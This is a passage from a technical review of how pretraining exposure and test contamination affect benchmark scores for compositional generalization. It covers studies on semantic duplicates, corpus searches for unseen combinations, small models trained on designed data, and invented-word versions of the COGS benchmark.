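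Translating test questions can hide a model's exposure to them. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then tested them on the English originals. Accuracy rose in all four as the share of translated questions increased. The largest gain was from 57.7% to 69.0%, and the smallest from 55.3% to 58.1%. A standard detection method that looks for suspiciously confident predictions did no better than chance at identifying the questions used in training. On a reading test that supplies the relevant passage with each question, the effect on accuracy was mixed, so the benefit of exposure depends on the task. Fine-tuning on a concentrated set of translations also exposes a model to them more heavily than pretraining on a web corpus in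 which they are scattered.

### The soft contamination study

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common semantic exposure is and how much it raises scores. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. This definition resembles Pruthi and colleagues' composition equivalence, which also compares items by what a model has to compute rather than by their form.

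The researchers studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program converted every test item and training passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and picked out the passages closest to each test item. A language model then judged whether each of these passages duplicated the test item.

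Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest matches in each training dataset. So did 75.9% of the harder problems from the programming site CodeForces. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the model judging the pairs missed some duplicates. But that model also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had labeled as non-duplicates. At that rate, most problems would have a false match among their 100 candidates, so the result depends on a second check, in which a stronger model reviewed the accepted pairs. The MBPP figure is more reliable than the CodeForces figure because about 40% of the sampled close matches for MBPP were duplicates.

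Developers try to remove test items from their training data, but they mostly look for shared strings. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published methods to the duplicates they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the methods removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers divided each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of one half. From MuSR, a collection of reasoning problems set in long stories, they used only the murder mysteries, and the duplicates were new stories with the same underlying logic. They paraphrased the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic and wrote alternative versions of the questions and programs in MBPP. The table gives percent accuracy on the duplicated half, then on the other half.

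| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After exact duplicates | After semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

After fine-tuning on duplicates of some MuSR mysteries, the model improved just as much on the mysteries that had not been duplicated. Fine-tuning on passages that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates made little difference, so a shared topic does not explain the gain. Accuracy on another set of detective stories stayed at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that gains extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that gains do not extend to related benchmarks is weak, because 28% is close to chance on the detective stories, and fine-tuning on MBPP duplicates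 raised accuracy on a related programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%.

The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that a typical MBPP item has about four semantic duplicates in every 10,000 training examples, so they mixed duplicates of half of the MuSR mysteries into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 percentage points higher on the other half of the mysteries than models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference was because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

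None of these benchmarks withholds combinations, so the study does not measure combination leakage directly. But it shows that a model can score higher on items that have no copy in its training data. A developer who removes copies of a compositional test therefore cannot assume that the remaining data will not inflate the score.

Post-training can also expose a model to test items. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, an error that its developers have since fixed. The model's score on ZebraLogic had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Developers also rewrite existing examples on a large scale to make synthetic training data. A rewritten example may keep the structure of the original and change the details, which is how many compositional tests create their "new" items.

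### How a small leak changes compound divergence

The measure that Keysers and colleagues proposed for splits is very sensitive to leakage. In the example of the four film questions, training contained who + direct and did + produce, the test contained did + direct and who + produce, and the compound divergence was 1. Suppose we now count pretraining as part of training, and a fraction ε of all the training compounds consists equally of the two test compounds. Each test compound then has a frequency of ε/2 in training and ½ in the test. The other two compounds add nothing to the sum, because they do not occur in the test:

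C₀.₁ = 2 × (ε/2)^0.1 × (½)^0.9 = ε^0.1

The compound divergence is therefore 1 − ε^0.1. If one training compound in a hundred is a leaked test compound, the divergence falls from 1 to about 0.37. Even one in a million lowers it to 0.75, and six in a million lower it to 0.70, about the same as in the hardest CFQ splits. The atom divergence stays at 0 because the leaked compounds contain the same four atoms in equal numbers.

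This result comes from the measure's exponent of 0.1 and is not a finding about models. With an exponent of 0.5, a leak of one in a million would leave the divergence at 0.999. Neither exponent reflects how much a model learns from a rare combination. Still, a rare combination can occur many times in a large corpus. In a corpus of ten billion compounds, a leak of one in a million would be ten thousand occurrences.

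### Withholding a combination from pretraining

Researchers could remove the chosen combinations from the corpus and train the model again, but they would have to repeat the pretraining for each new set of combinations. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* points out how expensive it is to train a very large model on several different datasets. Researchers outside the company that built the model also would not have the data.

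Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained a separate model for each condition, using five model sizes and adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to the corpus. They explain that this design gave them tighter control, but its expense limited the size of their models. The largest had 344 million weights, about one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3.

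The same difficulty affects splits based on divergence. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) applies Keysers and colleagues' method to translation and notes that it does not work directly for a model whose pretraining data the experimenter cannot change. One could instead leave the corpus as it is and build a test set to suit it, although the desired divergences might be harder to reach. For a published corpus, this would mean testing combinations that the corpus lacks.

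### The combinations that a corpus lacks

Such a test would be a biased sample of combinations. Suppose a corpus contains a billion pairs of an adjective and a noun, and that a certain adjective and a certain noun each fill one in 10,000 of those positions. If words combined at random, this pair would occur about ten times:

10⁹ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10

Suppose two words are common enough that we would expect them to occur together ten times in the pretraining data by chance. If the pair never occurs, there is probably a reason, for instance that nobody needs to describe a thunderstorm as plaid. If both words were ten times rarer, we would expect only 0.1 occurrences, so the pair's absence would need no explanation, but a model might fail on it because it had too few examples to learn the words well. Absent combinations therefore tend to be either odd or made of rare words, and failure on them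 is weak evidence about a model's ability to combine familiar words in ordinary ways.

Test designers filter out odd combinations. Keysers and colleagues' program discards a question as unnatural if nothing in Freebase would satisfy it, and also removes questions such as "Was Strange Days directed by a female person whose gender is female?" Such filters make a test more realistic, but they favour the kind of question that people are likely to have written already.

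*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) discusses the same problem for models that match images with text. One earlier benchmark needed artificially generated images to ensure that its pairs of attributes and objects were novel. The 2025 paper uses combinations that are absent from the pretraining data but present in real-world benchmarks. Absent combinations are therefore not always artificial, but they may still differ from the combinations that people use most.

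### How often researchers have considered pretraining

In 2022, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers and found none that tested compositional generalization between a model's pretraining data and its later training data. The reviewers considered such tests theoretically difficult because it is unclear how to assess compositionality in a model that learns only from text, where form and meaning are not separate. They also found that a growing share of studies simply assumed that the test data differed from the training data, most often when testing pretrained models directly. The review covered only papers in one archive that mentioned generalization in their title or abstract, so it may have missed some work.

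This has partly changed. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) varied the proportion of computer code in the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on COGS and other compositional tests. This can show whether code helps, but it does not control which individual combinations a model sees. The study of image–text models checks individual combinations against the pretraining data. However, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that the field still has no standard way to evaluate compositional generalization. Its own framework, validated by training more than 5,000 vision models, is for supervised learning, where the experimenter supplies labeled training data.

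### Exposure without memorization

A critic could accept that leakage is common but deny that it matters much. A model that has seen a combination may still work out the answer from the parts. It may also have seen the combination without the answer that the test requires. Ordinary web pages contain sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, but usually without the logical forms that COGS requires as answers.

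Schaeffer and colleagues' results offer some support for this objection. Their models did much better on the MATH test once the corpus contained about 100 copies of it. But when the problems were reworded or their numbers changed, accuracy never exceeded 0.04%, the same as without contamination. Training for longer on fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies. If even repeated exposure to a test item does not help with a variant of it, a few scattered occurrences of a combination may have little effect on a compositional test. However, these small models had almost no mathematical ability, so they may have been able only to memorize. The much larger models in Spiesberger and colleagues' study improved on items that had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data.

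*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the largest models tend to show much weaker signs of contamination, and conjectured that they depend more on generalization. Alternatively, the detector may work less well on large models. *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024) replaced the meaningful words in a test of logical inference with invented ones, saw the same trends, and concluded that pretraining data had not affected its results. Yet accuracy generally fell, so earlier exposure may have raised the original scores even if it did not change the comparison between conditions.

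If the objection is right, a split of the fine-tuning data can measure compositional generalization reasonably well despite leakage, and prompts lose much of their advantage. But exposure might matter for some models or tests and not for others. The natural check is to compare a model's accuracy on combinations it has seen with its accuracy on those it has not, but this requires the missing information about pretraining.

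Leakage usually raises scores, so it casts less doubt on a model's failures than on its successes. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* acknowledges that its pretrained models may already have seen the combinations withheld for testing. The models still did much worse on those combinations than on a random split of the same data. Earlier exposure is unlikely to explain that gap, but it could have explained a high score on them.

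## Searching the corpus, training from scratch, and tests without a split

Experimenters can deal with combination leakage without putting new concepts in a prompt. If a model's pretraining corpus is public, they can search it and test only combinations that never occur there. They can also train a small model on data they design, or use tests that don't divide examples into training and test sets. If these methods work well, there is less reason to prefer few-shot prompts.

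### Object combinations that CLIP never saw

One of the clearest examples of a corpus search concerns CLIP models, which match images with text and are not language models. They learn from captioned images to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its caption, so they can find the image in a collection that best matches a caption, or the caption that best matches an image.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues took their test items from two standard collections of captioned photographs. They listed 945 nouns from the captions as possible objects. An object counted as present in a pretraining example if the caption contained the noun and an image-tagging program found the object in the picture. For each test item x, they computed a co-occurrence count:

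f∩(x) = the number of pretraining examples that contain every object in x

An item qualified as a new combination if each of its objects occurred in the pretraining data but never together in one example. For instance, a caption about a giraffe and a sofa would qualify if some examples included giraffes and others included sofas, but none included both.

Between 17% and 44% of the items qualified when the task was to find an image for a caption, and the share was generally lower for larger pretraining datasets. When the task was to find a caption for an image, 89% to 98% qualified, because images contain many background objects that captions leave out. The criterion is weaker for crowded images, since a picture of ten objects qualifies if no pretraining example contains all ten, even if every pair of them is common. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check pairs within larger groups.

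They tested eleven CLIP models pretrained on five datasets, the largest with 400 million images. An answer counted as correct if the right item was among the model's top ten choices. The models did about as well on new combinations as on known ones when searching for images, and only slightly worse when searching for captions.

Wiedemer and colleagues could also predict accuracy from how often each object occurred in the pretraining data. For an item with n objects, they used the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

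f_avg = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × ... × f(oₙ))^(1/n)

If one object occurs a million times and another occurs 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, whereas the ordinary average is 500,050. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to the rarer object, which suits the researchers' assumption that the model recognizes each object independently, so that its chances of recognizing each one multiply. Accuracy rose with this mean for both known and new combinations. The researchers concluded that CLIP learns about objects separately and can recombine them, and that it does worst on objects it has rarely seen.

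### Attaching attributes to the right objects

*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (Peng, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable result. It examined bindings, in which an attribute belongs to a particular object. For instance, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere binds "red" to the cube and "blue" to the sphere. The study used synthetic data to compare test items whose bindings were all familiar, partly unfamiliar or all unfamiliar. Across nine versions of CLIP, accuracy fell from each of these groups to the next.

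They also found that a model could do well on an existing benchmark by choosing whichever caption describes more familiar things. Each item pairs a correct caption with one that swaps the attributes, such as "brown horse, green grass" and "green horse, brown grass". Correct captions shared bindings with COCO, a well-known collection of captioned photographs, 79.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the swapped captions. Only 1.2% of the items had no bindings in common with COCO. When Peng and colleagues kept only items for which all or none of the bindings occurred in COCO, the ranking of the competing methods changed. However, COCO is only a stand-in for the training data, so some bindings that it lacks may still have been familiar to the models.

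The two studies tested different kinds of combination, which probably explains much of the disagreement. To find a photograph of a giraffe and a sofa, a model has to detect both objects but does not have to relate them. In a binding test, both descriptions contain the same words, so detecting the parts is not enough. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) had already reported poor results on tests of this kind. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* found that CLIP encodes which attribute belongs to which object but makes little use of this information when it matches an image with a text. Wiedemer and colleagues warned that binding attributes to several objects might not follow the pattern they had found.

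The type of combination can't be the whole explanation, because Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found an effect of familiarity on pairs of objects too. They measured familiarity by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

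They generated images of 200,000 pairs and had CLIP identify one object in each. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The rarity of individual objects cannot explain this gap, since PMI adjusts for how common each word is. Pasting a small picture of an unrelated object into a real photograph produced a similar gap of 10 points.

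Qu and Xie compared the most and least familiar combinations, whereas the "known" combinations in the retrieval study included some that may have occurred only once. Qu and Xie's task was also stricter, because it required one correct label instead of a place in the top ten. Either difference could have hidden an effect of familiarity in the retrieval study. Even when a combination is known to be absent from a corpus, it is therefore still unclear how to measure its novelty or what a model must do to handle it.

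### Searching the corpora of language models

Researchers have run similar searches for language models. For *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) asked models questions such as whether a fake watch is still a watch. Of their 798 adjective-noun pairs, 180 never occurred in C4, a public web corpus that they used in place of the models' undisclosed training data. Almost all the models did as well on these pairs as on common ones.

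These results are weaker evidence for composition than they appear. The scoring accepted any answer close to the average human rating, and only one model beat a simple rule that gave one fixed answer for adjectives like "fake" and another for adjectives like "useful". A stricter version of the test supplied a short context that settled the answer, but only six of its 28 pairs were absent from C4. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the models combined the meanings or used some other heuristic.

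*Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the Pythia models, whose training corpus is public, preferred natural adjective orders, such as "large wooden box" over "wooden large box". The researchers searched the corpus and found that only 39 of 9,396 adjective pairs never occurred in it, too few for a reliable test. They therefore tested copies of the models saved early in training, when many more pairs were still new. These models chose the natural order for up to about 85% of the pairs they had not yet seen. This method finds new combinations that are neither odd nor rare, but it tests an unfinished model.

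The most demanding search was for combinations of facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model is meant to combine her birth year with the location of that year's Olympics, but it might answer "the United States" simply because that name often appears near hers.

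To rule this out, the researchers kept only questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion public documents. This filter also catches most paraphrases, since a sentence that states the combined fact has to name both entities in some form. It would have removed most of an earlier benchmark, in which 85% of the questions had a starting entity and answer that occurred together in a single public corpus.

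The final set contained 7,232 questions. Yang and colleagues counted only cases in which a model knew both facts separately, and told it to answer without writing out the intermediate step. GPT-4o answered 84.5% correctly when the connecting fact was a country but only 5.7% when it was a year. Nearly all the questions involved years, so its overall score was 7.6%. When it could write out its reasoning, the score rose to 92.8%. The researchers suspect that models do better with countries because pretraining more often presents facts about countries together. If so, a model can do better on a combination that is absent from the corpus when the corpus contains similar ones.

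They could not inspect GPT-4o's training data, but they had every training sequence for the smaller OLMo 7B. OLMo knew both facts for 110 questions at some stage of training, and it answered 13 of these correctly at some point. In 12 of the 13, it learned the separate facts before it could combine them. This is good evidence that a language model can combine facts it has never seen together, though OLMo rarely did.

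### Training small models on designed data

An experimenter who trains a model from scratch does not need to search for exposure. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, trained models of the GPT-2 design on sequences of three arbitrary tokens. The correct output was

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The function f₁ turned the first two tokens into an intermediate value, and f₂ combined this value with the third token. Both functions were random lookup tables, so the models could not use arithmetic or any other regularity as a shortcut. The main test used only table entries that had contributed to training examples, but in new combinations.

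The models never saw the intermediate values, so they had to infer them from inputs that gave the same output in the same context. Suppose that "A B" and "C D" have the same intermediate value. The training data show that "A B E" and "C D E" both give T, and that "A B F" gives U. A model that treats "A B" and "C D" as interchangeable, based on their one shared context, E, can work out that "C D F" also gives U.

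Chang and colleagues counted the shared contexts that supported each test item and found that accuracy rose strongly with this number. Accuracy on items with little support improved slowly even after very long training, although the training data covered all their parts. As a control, they tested items that needed a table entry missing from training. Accuracy on these stayed at chance, as it should, because the entries were random.

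The amount of data needed for perfect accuracy grew with the number of tokens at about the same rate for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. This suggests that model size may matter little here, but even the larger model is tiny by current standards. A network trained only on random tables also cannot learn general ways of combining things from ordinary text, as a large language model might. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about large language models.

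Full control also lets experimenters change one property of the training data at a time, which they can't do by searching an existing corpus. Pruthi and colleagues used three-layer networks so they could train on many different splits, and saw similar trends with twelve layers. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied which combinations vision models saw in training. When the training data had little variety, accuracy fell by between 27% and 95% on unseen combinations. Adding more kinds of combination helped, but adding more examples of the same combinations was not enough to fix the problem.

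Some researchers remove one construction from a small natural-language corpus and train a model on the rest. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" and repeated other sentences to keep the amount of training text the same. A model trained without the construction still scored about 41 percentage points above chance at recognizing acceptable examples, apparently because related constructions in the corpus helped.

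Such filters can be cautious without removing much text. To remove sentences that show which noun a word like "herself" refers to, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) discarded every sentence in which such a word followed at least two nouns or pronouns. This removed only 0.067% of a 100-million-word corpus. The researchers then inspected a sample by hand.

*Under the Influence* (2026) inserted invented words into models' training text. The models learned how to use a word from direct examples, such as seeing it before "loves herself", but did not generalize from indirect evidence.

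The compute needed to train from scratch also grows quickly. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* varied only the share of code in the data and used models with just 374 million weights. Repeating the pretraining would still take about 750 days on one of Google's specialized AI chips.

Corpus analysis and training from scratch can compensate for each other's weaknesses. *LECAT* (2026) first tests how published models learn about categories from their pretraining data. Because the pretraining documents vary so much, other differences between them could explain the results, so the paper also trains small models on synthetic text about invented categories, such as "valins".

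### Asking for the rule

To avoid a split, Xu and colleagues devised a test in which a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of dots and asterisks. Each letter controls four cells and has two possible values, so there are 16 strings. The model sees all 16 with their grids and has to write a program that describes how to produce the grids.

The score depends on how compactly the program represents the mapping. The researchers convert each program into a table whose entries link letters to cells, and add up the letters and cells in every entry. A fully compositional table has eight entries, one for each value of each letter, and each entry links one letter to four cells:

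8 × (1 + 4) = 40

A program that merely lists the examples has 16 entries, each linking four letters to all 16 cells:

16 × (4 + 16) = 320

Every wrong grid adds 20 to the total, the cost of listing that example separately. If L is the resulting size, limited to the range from 40 to 320, the score is

C = 100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40)

A fully compositional program therefore scores 100, and a list scores 0. A short program that gives wrong answers also scores badly. GPT-4o's programs for the simplest layout were nearly as compact as possible but scored 0 because they got almost every grid wrong.

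The researchers used four layouts, in which a letter controlled a row, a 2 × 2 block, a column or four random cells. The table gives average results over 30 mappings per layout for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025.

| Layout | Table size | Wrong grids out of 16 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 46.7 | 0.27 | 95.7 |
| Blocks | 150.9 | 0.47 | 57.1 |
| Columns | 243.5 | 0.07 | 27.3 |
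| Random | 318.1 | 0.07 | 0.7 |

The programs for random layouts were almost always correct, but they just listed the examples. An ordinary accuracy test on the same 16 examples would not have revealed this difference. The examples contain enough information to find the rule in every layout, because comparing two strings that differ in one letter shows which cells that letter controls. Lack of programming skill is also unlikely to explain the listing, because when the researchers stated the rules for random layouts in plain language, the four models they tested wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time.

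This test probably does not measure compositional generalization. A compact rule would extend to new strings, but the test contains no new strings. Listing the examples may also be the safest way for a model to get every grid right, so a low score does not prove that the model could not find the rule.

To test whether program scores were related to accuracy on new cases, Xu and colleagues showed models eight of the examples and asked for the grid of an unseen string. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode answered 86.7% correctly on block layouts, but its programs for those layouts scored only 1.9. Across the models and layouts, accuracy and program scores were not significantly correlated. Writing down a rule and applying it to a new case may be separate abilities, and the program score measures the first.

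Showing every combination also does not remove the influence of pretraining. When the letters still controlled whole rows but in a scrambled order, o3-mini's score fell from 95.7 to 73.2. The rule was no more complex, so the model seems to have relied on a learned tendency to match the first letter with the first row.

### What each method controls

| Method | What the experimenter controls or knows | Main cost |
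|---|---|---|
| Searching a corpus | Whether a combination occurs in the data searched | Requires a published corpus or a stand-in, and few ordinary combinations are absent |
| Training on designed data | Every example the model has seen | Small models and artificial tasks |
| Filtering natural text | Whether the text contains a chosen construction | A new training run for each construction |
| Asking for a program | Every example of the mapping | No unseen combinations to test |

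The second premise of the argument for prompts is therefore too strong for some models. When a developer publishes the corpus, experimenters can check whether two named entities ever occur together, and for OLMo 7B they can check the model's entire training history. The premise is more plausible for proprietary models, where experimenters can search only a substitute corpus, and for grammatical patterns that have no fixed wording to search for. In those cases, a few-shot prompt, unlike the other methods, lets experimenters test a large pretrained model on combinations they have designed and withheld.

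## Replacing familiar words with invented ones in a benchmark

Researchers who cannot search or redesign a model's pretraining data can still change the words in the test. Kim and colleagues replaced "hedgehog" and the other words whose uses COGS restricts with invented ones, fine-tuned pretrained models on the altered dataset, and measured how far the scores fell. Their experiments are the most direct evidence that exposure to words during pretraining distorts scores on a compositional test.

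Their models belong to the T5 family, which dates from around 2020, and the one they used most has about 220 million weights. The scores are therefore outdated as a measure of what language models can do, but researchers still use the method. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses invented words in all three of its experiments so that memorization cannot explain a model's success.

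### The wug test

The idea comes from research on children. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Berko showed children aged four to seven a picture of a bird-like creature and told them it was a wug. The children then saw two of them and had to complete the sentence "There are two ...", and 91% said "wugs". Berko reasoned that a child who says "witches" may have memorized the plural, but a child who gives "gutches" as the plural of "gutch" must know a rule.

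Kim and colleagues ask readers to imagine the same test with a slug in place of the wug. A child who answers "slugs" may just be remembering that word, so the answer doesn't show that the child knows a rule. They argue that "hedgehog" poses the same problem when researchers test a pretrained model on COGS.

Berko also included a few real words for comparison. While 91% of the children could say "glasses", only 36% could say "tasses", the plural of an invented word that rhymes with "glass", and 73% said "melted" but 33% said "motted". Many children evidently remembered "glasses" without having a rule that they could extend to new words. This inference depends on the result for "wugs", where the children did well with an invented word, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain their trouble with "tasses". A test of a language model needs a similar check that the model can handle invented words.

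### Two ways to make a word new

Kim and colleagues' first method used strings of letters such as "bahufowu". They made some strings short (7 to 14 letters) and others long (15 to 29), and either chose the letters at random or alternated consonants and vowels. They then searched C4, the web corpus on which T5 was pretrained, to make sure none of the strings occurred in it.

T5 splits an unknown string such as "bahufowu" into shorter tokens. The whole string is new to the model, but T5 learned an embedding, or list of numbers, for each of these tokens in pretraining.

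The second method was to add 21 new tokens to the vocabulary, each with its own embedding. A token that did not exist during pretraining cannot have occurred in the corpus, so this method does not require searching the corpus. However, the experimenter has to choose each embedding's initial values. Kim and colleagues tried random numbers, the average of the existing embeddings with some noise, and embeddings that T5 contains but never used in pretraining.

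In both methods, they changed the logical forms as well as the sentences, so the model has to reproduce "bahufowu" exactly to translate "Emma liked the bahufowu". They fine-tuned the model five times in each condition, for about 398 passes through the data, and checked that it had perfectly learned the training examples that introduce the restricted words. Without this check, a failure to generalize might only mean that the model had not learned the word.

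They also built Test-Lex, a control set of 12,000 sentences that use the restricted words in familiar ways. If training includes "The bahufowu ate the cake", Test-Lex might include "The bahufowu ate the donut", and the compositional test would include "The girl saw the bahufowu". The ordinary COGS test set can't serve as this control because it contains none of the restricted words. The model scored 99.8% or more on it in every condition.

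The table gives percent accuracy for T5-base. A withheld use is one that does not appear in the fine-tuning data, such as "bahufowu" as an object. The generalization gap is accuracy on familiar uses minus accuracy on withheld uses, in percentage points.

| Form of the restricted words | All 21 COGS cases | Withheld uses | Familiar uses (Test-Lex) | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 1.0 |
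| Long random strings | 68.1 | 78.6 | 78.3 | −0.3 |
| Short random strings | 69.2 | 79.8 | 75.0 | −4.8 |
| Long strings with alternating vowels | 69.0 | 79.5 | 73.9 | −5.6 |
| Short strings with alternating vowels | 64.2 | 74.0 | 69.9 | −4.1 |
| New embeddings, random start | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 | 42.5 |
| New embeddings, average start | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 | 30.9 |
| New embeddings, leftover | 5.9 | 6.8 | 40.4 | 33.6 |

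The first column of scores covers all 21 cases in COGS, while the second covers only the 18 lexical ones, in which a familiar word goes into a familiar structure. The other three cases are structural, and the model scored 5.3% on them with the original words. The well-known figure of 83% is thus an average of near-perfect and near-zero results:

(18 × 96.3 + 3 × 5.3) / 21 = 83.3

A model that solved every lexical case and no structural case would score 85.7%. Kim and colleagues' method does not help with the structural cases, because a new word in "The bahufowu on the table burned" does not change how often sentences of that form appeared in the pretraining data. Controlling for that exposure would require removing sentences with that structure from the data.

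### What the new strings show

With new strings, accuracy on the whole test fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%. Kim and colleagues call this drop of 14 to 19 points "overestimation due to uncontrolled lexical exposure". The term suggests that T5's original score was partly due to its pretraining data and overstated its ability to generalize.

The control set suggests that most of the fall could reflect difficulty with strange words rather than a failure to recombine them. If T5 had depended on having seen "hedgehog" as an object, new strings should have hurt withheld uses more than familiar ones. Instead, accuracy fell by 17 to 22 points on withheld uses and by 19 to 27 on familiar ones. The model made at least as many mistakes when "bahufowu" stayed in the position where it had learned the word.

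The two sets don't match exactly. In five of the 18 lexical cases, Kim and Linzen introduced the restricted word on its own, as in "shark", so there is no familiar sentence position in which to test it, and Test-Lex probably leaves these cases out. If they are easier than the others, they would raise the average for withheld uses and could hide a small gap. But they would have to be much easier to hide a gap large enough to explain the whole fall.

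It is not clear what made the strings difficult. The model did no worse on long strings than on short ones, which is evidence against copying errors as the cause, since one wrong letter makes an answer wrong and long strings offer more chances for a mistake. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that T5 had learned to treat each string as a unit.

The original score overestimates how well T5 handles a word that appears in its training data only in one fine-tuning example. The results with strings do not show that the score also overestimates how well T5 can use a word in a new way once it can handle the word at all.

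Every test with invented words needs a control that uses the same words in familiar combinations. Without it, an experimenter cannot tell whether a model's errors come from the recombination or from the words themselves. Suppose a model gets 75% of withheld combinations right. If it gets 98% of familiar combinations right, it has trouble recombining the words. If it gets 76% right, its trouble is with the words, and the test shows almost nothing about recombination.

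### What the new embeddings show

New, randomly initialized embeddings gave the opposite pattern. The model's accuracy was 79% on familiar uses, about the same as with strings, but only 37% on withheld uses. The control set rules out the simplest explanation for the low score, that the words were too strange. The model was not just avoiding the new tokens either, since about 97% of its answers on the lexical cases contained one, as they should. It had learned how to use each word in one kind of sentence but usually could not use it in another.

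The sentences and their structures were the same in every condition, so Kim and colleagues attribute the variation to how the model represented the words. They argue that a learner with truly systematic rules would not be so sensitive to those representations. If it can translate "John saw Mary", it should be able to translate "Mary saw John", whatever embeddings represent the names.

Adding embeddings may damage the model, and the result may reflect that damage, but the details do not fit a simple version of this objection. Researchers had proposed the average start because it keeps new embeddings close to existing ones, yet it led to much worse results than random numbers did. Kim and colleagues say the choice of method depends on the experimenter's question. Strings suit a test of how a model handles unfamiliar words in ordinary text, and they resemble the invented words that psychologists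 use with people. New embeddings matter to someone who plans to extend a model's vocabulary. Someone who wants to know whether a network implements a symbol system should try both and check that the results agree.

A few-shot prompt does not add embeddings to a model, so the results with strings are the closer comparison for tests in the prompt.

### Does more pretraining make it worse?

Kim and colleagues also compared versions of a smaller model, T5-small, using new, randomly initialized embeddings. The fully pretrained version scored 28% on the COGS generalization set, while a version with no pretraining scored 75%. The researchers call this a case of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as model size, training data or compute increases.

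The intermediate versions make that description doubtful. Accuracy fell to 52% with 50 million tokens of pretraining, but it was 79% with 100 million and 72% with a billion. The overall correlation between the amount of data and accuracy was weak (−0.29, p = 0.07). The generalization gap on lexical cases was between 2 and 8 points for every version except the fully pretrained one, where it was 48 points. That version was pretrained on a trillion tokens from C4, while the other pretrained versions used at most a billion from Wikipedia. The released T5-small did much worse than an untrained copy, but the experiment can't show whether the amount of data, the type of data or something else about the training was responsible.

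An untrained model may have an advantage in this test because all its embeddings start as random numbers, including those for "girl" and "cake". What it learns about these words may therefore transfer more easily to the added tokens. In a pretrained model, the added tokens are new, while thousands of other words already have trained embeddings.

Results from Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, fit this explanation. Orhan had reported the 83% score that Kim and colleagues re-examined, and had compared several kinds of pretraining:

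| Model | Main pretraining data | Accuracy on COGS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | English web text | 83.3 |
| mT5-base | Text in 101 languages, under 5% English | 83.4 |
| CodeT5-base | Computer code | 82.6 |
| Marian | German-to-French translation | 83.4 |
| ProtT5 (T5-base size) | Protein sequences | 16.1 |
| T5-base | None | 32.3 |

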